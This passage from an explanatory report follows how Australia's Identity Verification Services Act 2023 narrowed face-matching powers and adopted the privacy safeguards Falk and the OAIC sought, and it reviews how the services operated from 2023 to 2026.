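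If the words are Falk's, they suggest that someone working on the committee's report had read her letter. But Hastie used them to illustrate support for the bill's aims, so they don't suggest that her criticisms led to the redraft.

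## Which of the safeguards later became law?

The redraft the committee asked for did not appear before the next election. The 2019 bills lapsed when the House was dissolved in April 2022, according to *Identity Verification Services Bill 2023*, a briefing for members of parliament by Hamilton, Nielfi and colleagues. A new Labor government introduced a much narrower bill in September 2023, and most of what Falk had wanted became law that December.

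Meanwhile, the matching services kept running without a law of their own. In 2022 about 2,700 agencies and companies used the Document Verification Service more than 140 million times, and the Face Verification Service (FVS) handled about 2.6 million transactions in 2022–23, according to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction* to its report on the new bill. The government relied on both services for myGovID, the login for online tax and welfare services. myGovID had more than 11.3 million accounts, about a third of them verified through the FVS.

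Police also used the FIS on a small scale. The Attorney-General's Department, which replaced Home Affairs as the responsible department, told the senators that state police had used it on three occasions between 2018 and 2021, in trials and pilot programs. The department's *Identity Verification Services Act 2023 Annual Report 2023–24* recorded 74 uses in the year to June 2024. All 74 came before the new law's limits took effect, and the department said they followed the agreements in force at the time.

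At a Senate hearing in October 2023, the Greens senator David Shoebridge asked whether the existing arrangements were lawful. Tara Inverarity, a senior official in the department, said that the services were in daily use and that she would not discuss legal advice. *Additional Comments by Senator David Shoebridge* raised the concern that the government was hurrying because it knew the scheme was unlawful. Governments routinely keep legal advice confidential, so Inverarity's refusal is weak evidence either way.

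### A narrower bill

Mark Dreyfus, by then attorney-general, introduced the Identity Verification Services Bill on 13 September 2023. iTnews' *Gov to scale back one-to-many face matching by law enforcement* described it as a cut-down version of the 2019 bill. The new bill left out the One Person One Licence Service, the service for checking road agencies' records and the identity data sharing service. It also dropped the minister's power to make rules adding new services or types of identification information. It kept the document check, the FVS and the FIS.

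The biggest change was to the FIS. Under sections 16 to 18 of the Act, an agency can search for an unknown face only to protect a "shielded person" or someone associated with one. Shielded persons are mainly undercover officers and protected witnesses with legally assumed identities. Hamilton and colleagues pointed out that the bill did not define who counts as an associate.

The department kept this exception because a criminal could use an ordinary identity check to expose someone living under an assumed name. For example, if an undercover officer's old passport still carries her real name, her agency can search for her face, find that record and presumably arrange for it not to give her away. The officer who requests the search must be trained in comparing faces and have a manager's approval to make such requests. A more senior person must also endorse the request, but can do so after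 it is sent.

Police can no longer use the hub to identify an unknown person from an image, such as a still from a robbery, however serious the offence. This is stricter than both the three-year threshold Falk wanted in the bill and the warrant requirement the Human Rights Commission proposed. But the restriction covers only the federal matching services. The Act does not regulate face matching that police do on their own systems, and passport law already let the foreign affairs department give photos to many agencies.

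The companion Act on passports took effect on 14 June 2024, according to the Federal Register of Legislation. The 2019 version would have let computers make any decision under passport law. The 2023 bill, as introduced, let computers do no more than disclose information for the document check and the FVS. It also let the foreign minister name further services that could receive passport data, although Hamilton and colleagues thought those disclosures could not be automatic.

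### Consent, breaches and encryption

The new Act puts many of its privacy rules into participation agreements. Every user must be party to one, and the department must publish the agreements, except for sensitive passages. Sections 9 to 12 list what each agreement must contain.

Before a bank can check a customer's face, for example, it must get her express consent. It must also tell her how it will use and dispose of her photo, whether it will keep the photo for other purposes, and what happens if she refuses. Once the bank no longer needs a photo it created for the check, it must take reasonable steps to destroy the photo, unless a law or court order requires otherwise. It may not use what it learns to profile her or market anything to her. Government agencies also need consent, except for requests to protect shielded persons.

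Consent protects people less when they have no practical alternative, as the Law Council objected. The department replied that the bill did not force organisations to use the services, and that organisations could check identity in other ways. But the Act does not require a business to offer an alternative.

A user that has a security breach must report it to the department. If the breach exposes identification information and is likely to cause someone serious harm, the department must tell the information commissioner and the other parties affected. Those parties must then take reasonable steps to tell the people concerned. Section 25 requires the department to encrypt communications with the hubs and the driver licence database, and section 13 requires the information stored in that database to be encrypted.

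Section 12 provides for annual audits and compliance reports, and for the suspension or termination of a user's access if it breaks the agreement.

### Falk's five requests and the Act

The table compares the requests with the text Parliament passed, as published in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Identity Verification Services Act 2023* (2023).

| Falk's request in 2018 | Sections of the Act | Result |
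|---|---|---|
| Make the bill the main source of privacy protection | 9–13, 16–18, 25, 30 | Largely adopted |
| Limit councils and private bodies to the FVS | 5, 15, 17, 19 | Adopted in substance; they can also use the document check |
| Report data breaches, security incidents and false matches each year | 41(1)(d)–(i) | Adopted, but without a count of false matches |
| Reconsider the five-year wait for a review | 43 | Adopted; two reviews must start within two years |
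| Consult the information commissioner on all rules | 44(1B) | Adopted for rules that relate to privacy |

Some conditions are still outside the Act. Access policies, for example, come from a coordination group set up under the 2017 Intergovernmental Agreement, although the department must publish them. The criminal offence, now in section 30, also covers unauthorised access, but it still applies only to the department's staff and contractors. An accused person still has to produce some evidence of legal authority.

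The limit on private bodies comes from the definitions of the services. Section 17 allows only officers of certain government authorities to request an FIS search. Under section 19, a company or council that uses the FVS learns only whether the face matched. The minister cannot widen these definitions by making rules, so Parliament would have to change the law to give companies access to voice matching, for example.

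The annual report must cover security incidents, data breaches and what the department did about them. It must also give information about the accuracy of face-matching systems run by the Attorney-General's Department or the foreign affairs department. Test results might satisfy this requirement without showing how many customers a system wrongly rejected during the year. The report includes disclosures to prevent a threat to life or health, as Falk wanted, but not disclosures to anti-corruption bodies.

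Before making rules, the minister must publish a draft, allow at least 28 days for submissions and consider them. The minister must consult the commissioner only if the rules deal with matters related to the commissioner's privacy functions. Because the scheme is about personal information, this limit probably excludes little beyond subjects such as fees. The Act does not require the minister to give reasons for rejecting the commissioner's advice, although Dutton had promised this in 2018.

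### The OAIC's 2023 submission

Some of these safeguards were added to the bill by amendment. In a submission dated 4 October 2023, the OAIC (2023) broadly supported the bill, including its restrictions on one-to-many matching, but made eight recommendations. One cited the 2018 submission and repeated Falk's request for consultation on rules. The bill as introduced did not require this consultation.

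The OAIC was mainly concerned about enforcement. A company could break its participation agreement without breaking the Privacy Act, and the commissioner would have had no clear power to act. The department could have cut off the company's access, but the OAIC thought this would be difficult in practice if the company provided essential services. It therefore asked Parliament to treat privacy-related breaches of an agreement as interferences with privacy under the Privacy Act.

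Parliament used section 10A to let the OAIC act against organisations that breach their agreements on using identity checks. If a bank used the checks for marketing, a customer could now complain to the OAIC, and the bank could face civil penalties. The section applies only to bodies already subject to the Privacy Act, so it generally excludes state agencies. If a state road agency used the checks for marketing, the department could suspend its access, but the OAIC could not enforce the agreement.

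Parliament wrote three more of the recommendations into the Act:

- Section 6(6) makes identification information personal information under the Privacy Act.
- Section 33 lets department staff disclose protected information to the commissioner.
- Section 40 gives the commissioner's annual assessment the status of an ordinary Privacy Act assessment. The OAIC had warned that it would otherwise depend on whatever information the department agreed to provide.

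The OAIC also wanted better breach notification where state law was weak, and the duties in section 9 provided this. Its request about rules succeeded in the limited form described above. Its remaining two recommendations were that agreements must be consistent with the Australian Privacy Principles and that the bill must not alter anyone's existing privacy obligations. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee recommended in *Key issues*, the second chapter of its report, that both go in the explanatory memorandum, an option the OAIC had suggested.

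### Objections to the timing and the Privacy Act

Critics complained that the government was rushing the bill. Submissions were due on 2 October, less than three weeks after the Senate referred the bill to its committee. The OAIC's submission is dated two days after that deadline. The committee held one public hearing. Both houses had passed the bill by 7 December, twelve weeks after its introduction.

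Their other main objection was that the bill relied on an outdated Privacy Act, which the government was already planning to reform. Edward Santow of the Human Technology Institute, a university research centre, called this reliance "untenable". The Human Rights Commission wanted the privacy reforms finished first. Santow's institute and others pointed out that the government's draft Digital ID Bill had stronger protections, and proposed copying them into this bill if the government would not wait for the reforms.

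The department answered that waiting risked "making the perfect the enemy of the good", since the three reforms might never coincide. It argued that a link to the Privacy Act would keep the protections current as that Act improved. It also said the Digital ID Bill covered a whole identity system, whereas these services checked a person's identity for a single transaction. The Australian Banking Association also supported quick passage because banks wanted a better defence against stolen documents.

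The argument for linking the law to the Privacy Act is reasonable, but the link left people with the old protections until the reforms arrived. Delay, though, would have left services already used millions of times a month without a dedicated law. The government partly addressed critics' concerns with 38 amendments, including express consent, the ban on marketing and an early review, according to Information Age's *Identity verification bill passes with 38 changes*. Section 44(1A) also lets the minister add privacy requirements through rules, which Santow's institute had proposed as a fallback.

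Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, said the government had "rushed" the bill but welcomed its concessions, and the opposition voted for it. Shoebridge called the amended bill "passable". The government did not formally reply to the Senate committee until 19 March 2026 (Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *Government Response*, 2026).

Parliament amended the Privacy Act through a bill that received assent on 10 December 2024, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Government Response to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee Report* (2026). The latest version of the Identity Verification Services Act on the Federal Register of Legislation is dated the next day, so the privacy bill probably made a consequential change to that Act, though its list of sections stayed the same.

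### The services since the Act

The Act received assent on 14 December 2023, but most of its operating provisions began on 14 June 2024. The first rules, the Attorney-General's Department's *Identity Verification Services Rules 2024*, began the same day and prescribed matters needed to support the services.

The Attorney-General's Department's *Identity Verification Services Act 2023 Annual Report 2024–25* covers the first full year under the Act. Organisations used the document service about 133 million times, one agency used the FVS about 2.5 million times, and nobody used the FIS. The report recorded no data breaches, security incidents or suspensions. The lack of suspensions is weak evidence that users obeyed their agreements, because compliance reporting under the new agreements did not begin until October 2025.

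The commissioner's first assessment, the OAIC's *IVS Assessment Report Summary* (2024), covered the FVS. At 30 June 2024 the only user of the FVS was the tax office, which checked myGovID users' faces against passport photos. The OAIC found the department generally compliant but identified two medium privacy risks. Some of its documents were out of date, and the FVS participation agreement did not clearly include two terms the Act requires: one imposing a duty to destroy photos and one letting the agency supplying data limit its use. The department promised to fix the agreement as a priority.

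The commissioner gave the department the second assessment, the OAIC's *Identity verification services assessment of the Document Verification Service Hub*, on 20 November 2025. It found similar problems with the document service, reporting good practice overall and four medium risks. For example, the agreement for businesses restricted disclosure of a narrower class of information than the Act does, and the privacy statement did not mention the contractor that manages the service's IT. The department agreed to the recommendations but put off deciding on changes to the agreements until a broader update. The OAIC reviewed the agreements of the three largest users but not the users' own privacy practices, because section 40 covers only the department's conduct.

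In June 2026, private companies were still waiting for access to the FVS. The Attorney-General's Department expected to finalise their participation agreements in the coming months (*IVS Newsletter*, 2026). Western Australia, South Australia and Victoria had signed agreements for the driver licence database, but South Australia and Victoria were still connecting their systems. The limits on private access and on the use of licence photos had therefore been tested little in practice.

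By then the attorney-general had started both statutory reviews, led by Ken Saurajen. The Attorney-General's Department's *Terms of Reference* ask whether breaches of participation agreements should attract their own civil penalties, and whether governments should revise the 2017 Intergovernmental Agreement. Senators had wanted an interim review after 12 months to catch privacy and security problems early, but the government is running it alongside the main review. Both are due to finish by 14 June 2027, three years after the services came under the Act.
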